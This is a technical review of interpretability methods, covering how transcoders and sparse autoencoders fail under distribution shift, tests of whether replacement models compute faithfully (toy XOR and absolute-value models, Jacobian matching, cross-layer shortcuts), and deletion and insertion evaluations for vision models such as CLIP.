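The reported gains probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. Lim and colleagues chose the settings separately for each kind of shift, using both the causal score and the change in loss on held-out shifted text. This is legitimate because the final test used different prompts, but it makes the causal score both a tuning target and a measure of success. The main results also have no error bars, and they can be sensitive to the sample. For GPT-2 on adversarial text, refitting with 4,096 activation vectors instead of 2,048 raised the change in loss from 0.0014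 to 0.0121, and using 8,192 brought it back to 0.0018. With only 512 vectors, the causal score was the highest (1.034) and the change in loss was the worst (0.0383).

### Same feature, different effect

Changing a feature's decoder column while keeping the encoder fixed changes the feature's effect but not when it fires. On a prompt where the next word was "American", Lim and colleagues measured how much more three features supported 20 nationality words than 10 unrelated words. The total across the three features was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 after the repair. Their activations were identical in both cases, but together they switched from favoring the unrelated words to favoring the nationality words.

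That may well be a correction, but the example was favourable because the researchers selected the features by their effect after the repair. In a fairer test, they selected features on familiar text using the original dictionary, and the direction of a feature's effect stayed the same after the repair in 93 to 96 per cent of feature–prompt pairs. This is reassuring for the three kinds of concept they tested (nationalities, first names and professions), but anyone reusing old feature names after a refit should check them again.

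The problem could be worse for layer shares. The experiments used a per-layer transcoder at a single layer of each model, so they don't test compounding errors or how credit is divided between layers. In the cross-layer transcoders that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained, 12 × 12,288 = 147,456 features can write to the last MLP block of ViT-B/32. A regression on 2,048 activation vectors can't determine that many columns by itself. Many dictionaries would fit the data equally well while dividing credit differently between layers, and the penalties would determine which one the refit produced. The reconstruction could therefore improve while the layer shares came to depend partly on the penalty settings. Repeating the refit on different samples of images would show how stable the layer shares are.

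### Directions that were wrong from the start

Checking whether a dictionary's directions are correct requires knowing the true ones, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues built artificial activations by mixing known concepts, with more concepts than dimensions and only a few active at a time. One target concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list during training and only with concepts from the other half during testing, so each concept was familiar but the combinations were new.

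A poor result could come from the encoder or from the dictionary. An encoder uses a fixed rule learned from the training data, which may not suit new combinations. The alternative is to solve a fresh problem for every input,

minimise ½‖y − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

which looks for a few active features that reconstruct y well from the dictionary D. The researchers solved it with FISTA, a standard algorithm that repeatedly adjusts all the activations until they settle.

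When FISTA used the true dictionary, a simple classifier using its output correctly identified whether the target concept was strongly active in about 97 per cent of the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. But when FISTA used a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, it generally recovered the concepts little better than the autoencoder's own encoder did. The correlation between recovered and true concepts was about 0.15 to 0.4 for both. An older method, which learns its own dictionary by alternating between running FISTA and updating the dictionary's columns, reached correlations of 0.75 to 0.95 on smaller problems.

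The autoencoders' columns had the right length but often pointed in the wrong direction. With 5,000 concepts, their average cosine similarity to the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35. More training data barely helped. The older method also failed with this many concepts, so it isn't a ready-made solution for large models.

Better inference sometimes helps. With the best choice of λ, FISTA raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders with 5,000 concepts, still far below the result with the true dictionary. Unlike the other autoencoders, those that keep a fixed number of top features learned directions close to the true ones on small problems, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 at 100 concepts, but this advantage disappeared at larger sizes. In tests on two real language models, the older method classified slightly better than sparse autoencoders. None of those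 tests withheld combinations of concepts, so they don't show that the same failure occurs in real models.

A dictionary can be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose CLIP represents a cow as (1, 0, 0), grass as (0, 1, 0) and a beach as (0, 0, 1). The transcoder's training images include cows on grass, empty fields and empty beaches, but no cows anywhere else. Because the sparsity penalty favours using one feature instead of two, the transcoder learns a single "cow on grass" direction along (1, 1, 0), plus separate directions for grass and beach, and it reconstructs every training image perfectly.

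For a cow on a beach, the true output is (1, 0, 1). If activations can't be negative, the closest any encoder can get with this dictionary is (0.5, 0.5, 1), which loses a quarter of the energy. The attribution also credits a "cow on grass" feature for an image with no grass. The gap between subspaces can't detect this, because the dictionary's three directions still span the whole space, so Δ is zero for r = 3.

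A transcoder that allows negative activations, like the Abs-Top-k transcoders of Chatzoudis and colleagues, could reconstruct a cow on a beach exactly as "cow on grass" minus "grass" plus "beach". The explanation would still be odd, because it would use two grass features to describe a beach scene.

### Other repairs

Most alternatives train the dictionary further. The table compares them with the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer on adversarial text, using the transcoder results that Lim and colleagues report.

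| Repair | Training data | GPT-2: causal score | GPT-2: change in loss | Pythia: causal score | Pythia: change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.737 | 0.0473 | 1.021 | 0.0354 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 million tokens | 0.579 | 0.0105 | 1.502 | 0.0280 |
| Retraining from scratch | 100 million tokens | 0.528 | 0.2763 | 1.393 | 0.0305 |
| Residual boosting | 100 million tokens | 0.921 | 0.0212 | 1.530 | 0.0283 |
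| Training on the model's own text | 100 million tokens | 0.740 | 0.0586 | 1.171 | 0.0307 |
| Rotation and refit | About 2,000 vectors | 0.963 | 0.0014 | 1.693 | 0.0276 |

Retraining on the shifted text made the GPT-2 transcoder much worse by both measures, although the same procedure helped on Pythia. Training on the test domain would be expected to help, so the GPT-2 result may reflect that training run more than retraining in general. Fine-tuning GPT-2's transcoder improved the loss but lowered the causal score, so the two measures disagreed again.

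Fine-tuning can also damage performance on familiar inputs. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder for a language model on United Nations debates. The share of variance it explained rose from about 69 to 85 per cent on the debates but fell from 72 to 52 per cent on general text. A user would need to keep both versions and know which one to use for each input.

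Koriagin and colleagues' residual boosting avoids this by leaving the old dictionary unchanged. A second, smaller autoencoder is trained on the same activations to predict the first one's error, and the two outputs are added. (*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a longer sequence of autoencoders, each learning the error that remains.) On the debates, boosting raised the explained variance from 69 to 77 per cent with about five more active features per token, and performance on general text didn't change. But a booster trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the explained variance on general text by up to 31 per cent.

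Boosting is attractive for attribution graphs because it turns part of an error node into inspectable features and leaves the old features' columns unchanged. But it can't correct a wrong direction. In the cow example, the missing part is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so a booster could learn a feature for "cow, but no grass". The reconstruction would then be perfect, but the graph would still credit "cow on grass" for a cow on a beach.

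In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on text generated by the language model itself. They reasoned that outside data may contain material the model never learned to handle, which could lead the autoencoder to learn features the model doesn't have. As a rough test, they counted features that fired often on random sequences of tokens, and found fewer of these in five of seven models. However, the features were less reproducible. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 18 per cent recurred when they repeated training with a different random seed, compared with 22 per cent for autoencoders trained on web text.

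This repair doesn't transfer to CLIP or DINOv2 because they can't generate images, though it could suit an image generator such as FLUX. It also addresses a different problem, which is data unfamiliar to the *model* and not just to the transcoder.

### Testing the two accounts on images

If Lim and colleagues are right, the transcoder's error on images should grow as the active directions rotate. Researchers could check this by computing M for each MLP block on clean photographs and at each of the five severity levels of a corruption, again treating the [CLS] token and the patch tokens separately. The error should grow most in the layers where the gap grows most. The gap should be small for ImageNet-V2, which Olson and colleagues describe as a minor shift, and larger for sketches.

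Two random halves of the familiar images will also differ slightly, so the gap between them gives a baseline. Subtracting the average familiar output, as with the layer shares, would prevent a vector common to every image from hiding the rotation.

Testing the repair also needs a control. Researchers could refit one copy of the dictionary on shifted images and another on the same number of new familiar images, then compare both on held-out shifted images. Only the first copy's advantage over the second counts as repairing the shift. The flip rate would be a better measure than the causal score because it compares the replacement model with the original. If refitting repairs little, the encoder may be the cause, since refitting can't help a feature that doesn't fire.

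The account from Barin-Pacela and colleagues predicts errors on new combinations even when every part is familiar. One could test this by training two transcoders on the same CLIP model, with equal numbers of images of cows, other animals, fields and beaches, but with cows on beaches in only one training set. If the transcoder trained without that combination does clearly worse on new photographs of cows on beaches, while the two do equally well on cows in fields and on empty beaches, the missing combination is the likely cause. Waterbirds, a benchmark that pairs birds with typical and unusual backgrounds, could also be used for this test.

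A further test can separate encoder failures from dictionary failures. For each shifted image, it searches for the combination of dictionary columns that best reconstructs the true MLP output, with the same limit on active features as the transcoder. This shows how well the dictionary could reconstruct the output with ideal choices. It isn't a repair, because the search uses the output that the transcoder is supposed to predict.

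| Best reconstruction from the search | Gap | More likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| About as good as on familiar images | Any | The encoder activates the wrong features |
| Worse than on familiar images | Clearly larger | The active directions have moved |
| Worse than on familiar images | About the same | The learned directions don't match the model's concepts |

Choosing the best 128 of 12,288 columns can fit almost any vector fairly well, so the comparison with familiar images has to use the same search. For the same reason, a good fit from the search doesn't show that the columns correspond to anything CLIP uses.

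## Checking that the transcoder computes as the model does

Mechanistic faithfulness (reaching the output by the same steps as the original model) is hard to check in a real network because nobody knows the true steps. Researchers avoided this problem in two toy models by starting from a computation they wrote down themselves.

### Memorising what the model did not

Olah's toy model takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector, using two neurons per entry:

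yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry in the training inputs is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs with a sparsity penalty recovered almost exactly the right features, one for each neuron.

Olah then added a single repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which made up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature,

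p · ReLU(w(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b),

where w and b are learned numbers. This feature recognises p and writes p as its output. The original model has nothing like it, and handles p as three separate entries that happen to equal 1. Memorising p helps the transcoder because one active feature then does the work of three. Whether it happened depended on the product of two things: how often p appeared and how heavily training penalised active features.

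The ordinary features for the first three entries also changed, so that they no longer fired on p. This matters on unfamiliar inputs, as a version with round numbers shows. Let the memorising feature be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and let each ordinary feature subtract the other two entries, so that the one for x₁ is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃). This transcoder is correct on p and on (0.8, 0, 0). But on (0.8, 0.8, 0) every feature is zero, so it outputs zero where the original gives (0.8, 0.8, 0). If two of these entries are rarely non-zero together in training, this error adds almost nothing to the training loss.

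In CLIP, the early [CLS] token may be another such repeated input, since it appears in every image and, as noted earlier, hardly varies. A transcoder could easily learn a feature for it. That feature would be faithful only if CLIP's own neurons also treat the token as a special case, and reconstruction error can't show whether they do.

### Comparing Jacobians

The Jacobian of an MLP block is a matrix showing how much a small change in each input entry changes each output entry. For the first three entries at p, the original model's Jacobian has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In the round-number version above, all three rows of the transcoder's Jacobian are (1, 1, 1). The original and the transcoder give identical outputs at p but compute them differently. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original lowers only the first output, while the transcoder lowers all three.

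Olah therefore suggests Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. Computing them in full would be expensive (589,824 entries per token for a block with 768 inputs and outputs). It's enough to multiply both by a random vector v and compare the results, because the average of ‖(J_MLP − J_TC)v‖² is proportional to the full sum. In the example, the two matrices differ by 1 in six places, so the sum is 6. If the entries of v are randomly 1 or −1, the squared length is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, which also averages 6.

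In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features stayed slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and notes two limits. First, the transcoder can exploit the penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative offsets, which are barely active but have steep slopes. Second, matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain one strong direction for that concept and nine weak ones. The weak directions are side effects of the overlap, so a transcoder should leave them out.

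Sparsity also limits how closely a transcoder's Jacobian can match the MLP's. With k active features, the transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most k, so it can respond to at most k independent directions. If an MLP block in CLIP responded equally strongly in all 768 directions, the Jacobian of a transcoder with 128 active features could reach a cosine similarity of at most √(128/768) = 0.41 with the block's. Real blocks probably respond less evenly, which raises this limit, but any Jacobian score should still be reported with the maximum possible for that block.

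The scores from real language models are not encouraging. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that, in the 18-layer model Ameisen and colleagues used, the match between Jacobians seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. They suspect that transcoders break computation into overly specific pieces, such as a feature for "6 + 9 ends in 5", when the network may use a more general geometric method. Their alternative replaces features with small linear maps that are active only for certain inputs. It matched the Jacobian better, which is partly to be expected because each map can have a rank well above one.

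*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined which features make a transcoder's Jacobian match the MLP's. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Some features closely copied individual MLP neurons, in both the direction they read and the direction they write. The similarity was about 0.3 using these features alone and about 0.05 using all the others together.

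The other features were also less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed, most of the features that recurred were copies of neurons. In transcoders with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the number of neurons in the block (20,480 if positive and negative activations are counted separately).

The remaining features may still be meaningful. In one case study, transcoder features for "red" combined two to four neurons, each of which also responded to other things. The Jacobian also measures only the response to very small changes. But an attribution deserves less trust if it runs mostly through features that neither recur nor match the local computation. Someone could check whether CLIP's features do either with fairly little compute, by comparing each feature's weights with those of the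 block's neurons and training the transcoder twice.

A network built to have known features allows a more direct check. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses one whose MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity to these vectors was 52.6 per cent higher for a transcoder's learned directions than for a sparse autoencoder's. This supports choosing transcoders over autoencoders, but the gain is relative, so both methods' directions could still differ considerably from the known vectors.

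### A step that disappears

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* starts from a two-layer network with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR means that exactly one of the two is true, and each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

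If a and b differ, either e or f equals 1. If c and d differ, either g or h does. One neuron in the second layer then combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

So i is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they can't interfere with one another.

The researchers trained a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed every MLP output perfectly. The per-layer transcoder followed the original model's two steps, with a second-layer feature that took e, f, g and h as input. In the cross-layer transcoder, no second-layer feature fired. Its first-layer features had learned a lookup table, detecting combinations of a, b, c and d and writing the final answer directly. An attribution graph built from the cross-layer transcoder would attribute nothing to second-layer features,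 although the original model's second-layer neuron combines e, f, g and h.

### Why sparsity can reward the shortcut

When both pairs differ, as with a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, following the model's own steps requires three active features, for e, g and i. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use one first-layer feature that detects this combination and writes all three values. It counts as one active feature regardless of how many layers it writes to.

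Some penalties also increase with the size of what a feature writes, but they usually measure its combined length across layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 12 layers is penalized for a combined length of √12, or about 3.5. Twelve separate features that each write one of those vectors would be penalized for a total length of 12.

A lookup table normally needs many more features than a step-by-step computation, which should discourage the shortcut. The researchers accept this in principle, but they still expect some of the later computation to move into early features, because an active feature can write to more layers with almost no added penalty.

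The argument is plausible, but the toy model is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. One of the trained cross-layer transcoders used about two active features per input. Copying the model's five neurons would have used an average of only 1.25, since each neuron is active on a quarter of the inputs, so the shortcut was not the sparsest solution. The researchers did need strong sparsity pressure to make the second layer completely inactive, but something else about training must have helped produce the shortcut.

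One proposed fix is to compute the length separately for each layer and add the results, so that writing to 12 layers incurs a penalty of 12. A reader of the study who tried this on Qwen 3, another language model, reported little change in how active features were spread across layers.

The incentive may also differ for the ReLU-Top-k transcoders of Chatzoudis and colleagues, which keep the 128 largest features for each token. If that limit applies at every layer, training doesn't reward leaving later features inactive. But nothing discourages the shortcut either, because training doesn't penalize early features for writing to later layers. Early features may be supplying results that CLIP computes in several later steps, which is another possible reason for the large early shares that Chatzoudis and colleagues found for the [CLS] token.

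### Signs of skipping in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The same researchers looked for signs of skipping in real language models. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, the number of active features was similar across layers, so the activations probably did not cause the imbalance.

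For Gemma 2 2B, they used other groups' released transcoders and built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, credit for the top answer built up roughly evenly from layer to layer. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

Credit concentrated in early layers doesn't by itself prove that a transcoder has skipped anything. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* also found credit concentrated in the early and middle layers of CLIP, with a sharp fall after the seventh. Its transcoders were per-layer, so their features couldn't write directly to later layers' outputs. The study's MassFlow measure counts the same credit again at each depth, which may exaggerate the early layers' share. Comparing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same prompts is more informative than looking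 at either pattern alone.

The clearest disagreement was over the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for words about selling combined with features for lists of present-tense verbs to produce this answer. The verb-list features fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 newly written lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

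The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these verb features. Its main features traced almost directly back to individual words, which suggested that the model was simply reciting the text. Someone studying memorisation would draw opposite conclusions from the two graphs.

The steering results favour the per-layer account, since recitation doesn't easily explain features that work on new text. But the researchers acknowledge the cross-layer account could be right in this case. The two transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. One reader thought the example showed only that the cross-layer transcoder had missed a feature. The researchers replied that this was their point, and that the training objective encourages such omissions.

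Shabalin and Piotrowski add indirect evidence from two other cross-layer transcoders, also for language models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer where it read (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. It isn't decisive, because a feature that correctly merged the work of several layers would also be unlikely to resemble a single neuron.

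### Does it matter if the answers agree?

In the replies to the cross-layer study, a reader and one of the researchers disagreed about what faithfulness means. The reader cared about unfaithful circuits only insofar as they lead to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1. The researcher thought faithfulness was a stronger claim than predicting behaviour correctly. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but an explanation of how one model works would be false for the other.

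A simple lookup version of the toy model helps to show what each side is right about. It computes the answer in one step as the sum of four features,

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3),

one for each choice of signs. The table compares it with the original.

| Input or change | Original's answer | Lookup's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 inputs of 1 and −1 | Correct | Correct |
| Any inputs between −1 and 1 | Same as the lookup | Same as the original |
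| a = 1.5, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, with e set to 0 before the second layer | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows the kind of failure the reader had in mind. In the original, e = 1.5 and the other three values are 0, so i = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The lookup's largest feature is ReLU(2.5 + 0 − 3) = 0.

But the second row shows that a test on new inputs could easily miss the problem. Trying 0.5 or −0.2 in place of 1 and −1 would not reveal a difference, because the two versions agree on every input between −1 and 1 and differ only on some inputs outside that range. Similarly, a transcoder for CLIP might pass a test on blurred photographs and fail one on sketches, even though its steps were wrong in both cases.

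The last row needs no unfamiliar input because it changes only the intermediate value e and leaves a, b, c and d alone. The original's answer changes because its second layer depends on e, while the lookup's answer stays the same. This could matter even to someone interested only in future behaviour. In a small version of the fine-tuned-backbone shift, further training might alter the first layer so that it no longer computes e. The original's answer would then change on familiar inputs, but the lookup would keep predicting the old one.

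### Testing the intermediate step

Researchers can therefore test the two accounts by intervening on the original model at a step that only one of them includes. Suppose a cross-layer graph for a photograph of a dog runs straight from a fur feature at layer 2 to the MLP output at layer 10, while a per-layer graph passes through an ear feature at layer 6. They could then run the original CLIP, remove the ear feature's direction from the residual stream after layer 6, and measure the change in the MLP output at layer 10. If the part that supports "dog" shrinks, CLIP was using the ear direction, and the direct route is wrong or incomplete.

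The test needs a control in which researchers remove a random direction of the same size. The result may also depend on what they replace the ear direction with. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because the per-layer transcoder may have learned the wrong direction for the ear. Circuit tracing's perturbation checks, described earlier, also compare responses inside the two models, but they weren't designed to look for skipped steps.

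Comparing per-layer with cross-layer graphs is a good way to find places to intervene. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both transcoders were trained on the same images and could have memorised the same things.

Researchers can also detect a skipped step by comparing Jacobians block by block. In the XOR network, when both pairs differ, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount. In the trained cross-layer transcoder, no second-layer feature is active, so the corresponding derivative is zero. Comparing only the derivatives of the final answer with respect to the first inputs could miss this difference. For example, at a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both the original and the lookup version compute a − b + c − d − 3, so their derivatives are identical.

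Matching the hidden states between layers is a stricter test than matching outputs, but it isn't enough either. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied this test to transcoders trained to predict how reasoning training had changed a language model's MLP outputs. They replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer, and compared the final answers with the original model's. Partial replacement always did less damage than full replacement, which suggests that later layers weren't compensating for earlier errors.

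During training, they also passed one model's hidden state to the remaining layers of the other and penalised any change in the answer. Both ideas would be useful in CLIP. But the cross-layer transcoder in the XOR network reproduces every hidden state correctly, so comparing states would not reveal any error.

### Agreeing on the answer for different reasons

A replacement model could also give the right answer by relying on different parts of the image than the original does. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 11 language models, asking when an explanation of an open model also holds for a closed one. Their method also applies to transcoders, but their figures don't, because they compared separately trained models, while a replacement model shares most of its parts with the original.

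The study used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured how strongly each model favoured one answer, then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change. For each pair of models, it calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's results that the other's could explain. The median r² was 0.718 for how strongly the models favoured an answer and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. For the effects of removing single words, it was 0.168.

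The gap is smaller than it looks, because much of the agreement on answers is agreement about which questions should be answered yes. For questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for the effects of removing sentences. For questions whose correct answer was no, they were 0.407 and 0.429. When both models were right, the median was lower for answers than for effects, at 0.214 against 0.559 for yes and 0.197 against 0.508 for no. Keeping only correct answers narrows the range of confidence, which tends to lower r² for the answers. The study therefore doesn't support a general rule that models agree more on answers than on reasons, though it does show that a high score for one doesn't establish a high score for the other.

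The same comparison would work for a transcoder. Researchers would hide one image patch at a time, run both CLIP and the replacement model, and compare the changes in the score for "dog". They should make this comparison separately within each class. If they pooled many classes, the two models' "dog" scores would correlate well merely because both are high for dogs and low for cars.

Agreement also varied between inputs. Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o on 82 per cent of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, but on 47 per cent of the others. Photographs with one obvious object may also produce higher agreement, so a test set should include images where the evidence is spread out.

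This comparison looks only at the inputs and outputs of both models, so it would miss a skipped internal step. In the XOR example, changing the inputs slightly has the same effect on the original and the lookup version.

### When the search for a circuit creates one

Some methods look for a small circuit by pruning a network to a set of parts that still performs the task. They can produce circuits that the original network never used. The clearest demonstration is a replication of work on language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. The main appeal of these models is that pruning them gives small, readable circuits.

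As a check, the researcher behind the replication invented a nonsense task in which the model should write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". It's somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task took more nodes, but pruning still found a circuit for it even though the model presumably had no such mechanism.

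Another experiment resembles a distribution shift. The prompts contained two names, and the correct pronoun matched the first. The researcher pruned the model using only prompts where one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the resulting circuits seem to have done this, because they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the original model got 81 per cent of those prompts right. Runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data produced circuits with opposite behaviour.

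Parts of a circuit could also work differently after pruning. One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original, and an attention head that focused on the name in the original spread its attention evenly in the pruned model.

Attribution graphs are probably less vulnerable, as the researcher also expects, because ranking features by influence doesn't directly optimise for the right answer. But the risk grows if researchers try many ways of selecting features and keep the one that best preserves CLIP's label. A good control is to run the method on a nonsense task, such as linking photographs of dogs to the label "Tuesday". If it finds a circuit as small as the one for "dog", the "dog" circuit is weak evidence of how CLIP recognises dogs.

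### Which tests vision studies have run

Most of the tests inside vision encoders and image generators concern outputs. The table lists what the main studies have done.

| Test | Work on vision models |
|---|---|
| Compare final outputs | Chatzoudis and colleagues, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* and *DifFRACT* |
| Disturb high-credit features, with a random control | *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* |
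| Compare per-layer with cross-layer transcoders | Chatzoudis and colleagues, for accuracy but not for attributions |
| Intervene on a step that a transcoder graph includes or skips | Apparently none in the original model |
| Compare Jacobians | Apparently none |
| Compare the effects of hiding patches in the original and replacement models | Apparently none |

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska, 2026) comes closest to testing intermediate steps, though it doesn't use transcoders. It traces circuits through the original vision transformer, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. The method runs the network on an image with the class-specific content painted out, restores activations from the clean image along selected connections, and checks whether the output recovers.

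These circuits would be useful to compare with transcoder attributions. If restoring the connection from the MLP block at layer 6 to the one at layer 10 has a large effect in CLIP, but almost all paths in a cross-layer graph bypass layer 6, there would be reason to suspect that the graph skips a step. The comparison would be coarse, because each MLP block contains many features.

Some vision studies draw stronger conclusions than output tests support. *DifFRACT* judges its transcoders faithful enough for circuit analysis because the replacement model generates qualitatively the same images. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* describes the usual reconstruction loss as an explicit faithfulness term. That loss trains a transcoder to produce the right vector after each MLP block, but both toy models show that a transcoder can produce the right vector through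 the wrong computation.

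## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

To test whether CLIP uses an ear feature, researchers have to remove the feature and put something in its place. If they black out the patch with the ear and the score for "dog" falls, the cause may be the missing ear or the black square, which may never have appeared in CLIP's training images. Setting an activation to zero inside the network raises the same problem, because it can create a vector that no real image produces.

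### Deletion and insertion curves

To make a deletion curve, researchers start with the full image, remove the patches in order of attribution, highest first, and record the model's score for its original answer after each step. For an insertion curve, they start with every patch removed and restore the patches in the same order. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it, which in practice is the average score over the steps.

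Suppose an image has four patches and CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Deleting the patches one by one gives 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.34. Restoring them gives 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.66.

Deletion tests whether the top patches are necessary, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. The two tests can disagree. If a dog's head and body are each enough for CLIP to answer "dog", deleting the head doesn't change the answer, but restoring the head while every other patch stays deleted brings the answer back. Someone who ran only the deletion test would wrongly conclude that CLIP ignored the head.

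The same tests work on features, layers and connections. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested their layer shares by removing the layer with the largest share, and then by keeping only the top four.

### Four kinds of fill

| Fill | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means "absent" | A zero pixel is still a colour, and some activations are never zero |
| Average over many images | The average says nothing about this image | The average may be a value that never occurs |
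| Value from another image | The other image lacks the evidence in question | It may support the same answer, or bring evidence of its own |
| Inpainting (a model paints over the object) | The new content is neutral | Evidence in the background stays, and the model may invent objects |

Zero is a more natural replacement value for transcoder features than for most activations, because nearly all features are inactive on any given token. But it's a poor choice for a feature that is active on every image. The average works poorly for features that are rarely active, because it can be a value the feature never takes. For example, a feature that is 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the other has an average of 1.

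Replacing each of many features with its own average may create a combination of values that no image produces. Copying all the values from a single donor image avoids this, at least among the copied features.

Zero and average fills can also rank features differently. Suppose two features each add 1 to the "dog" score per unit of activation.

| Feature | Activation on this photograph | Average over photographs | Fall in score with zero fill | Fall in score with average fill |
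|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface texture | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Floppy ear | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Texture ranks above the ear with zero fill and below it with average fill. Both rankings are correct, because zero fill measures everything a feature adds to the score, while average fill measures what it adds beyond its effect on a typical photograph. Average fill is better for explaining why CLIP labeled this photograph "dog" but not other photographs.

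### Retraining, and why researchers moved away from it

The fill alone can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a new classifier trained on similarly damaged images reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, so most of the original drop came from the damaged images being unfamiliar to the first classifier.

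ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains new classifiers from scratch, five for each setting. A better ranking should cause a larger fall in accuracy. By this measure, several popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the attributions describe. This is a serious objection for transcoders, because the retrained network would have different activations and need a new transcoder.

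ROAR rewards attribution maps for finding the pixels that are informative in the *data*, whether or not the model used them. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give an example in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. An image has two pixels, and only the first determines the label. Some models rely on the first pixel and some on the second, and the attribution map correctly shows which. If someone then processes every map to rank the first pixel highest, the maps no longer carry any information about the model. Their ROAR score still improves, because deleting the first pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

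Retraining also lets a classifier infer the answer from the shape of the deleted area. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right, and the attribution method deletes the object, a retrained classifier can use the position of the hole. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on the deletion masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with one attribution method's masks, compared with about 85 per cent for a classifier given the full images.

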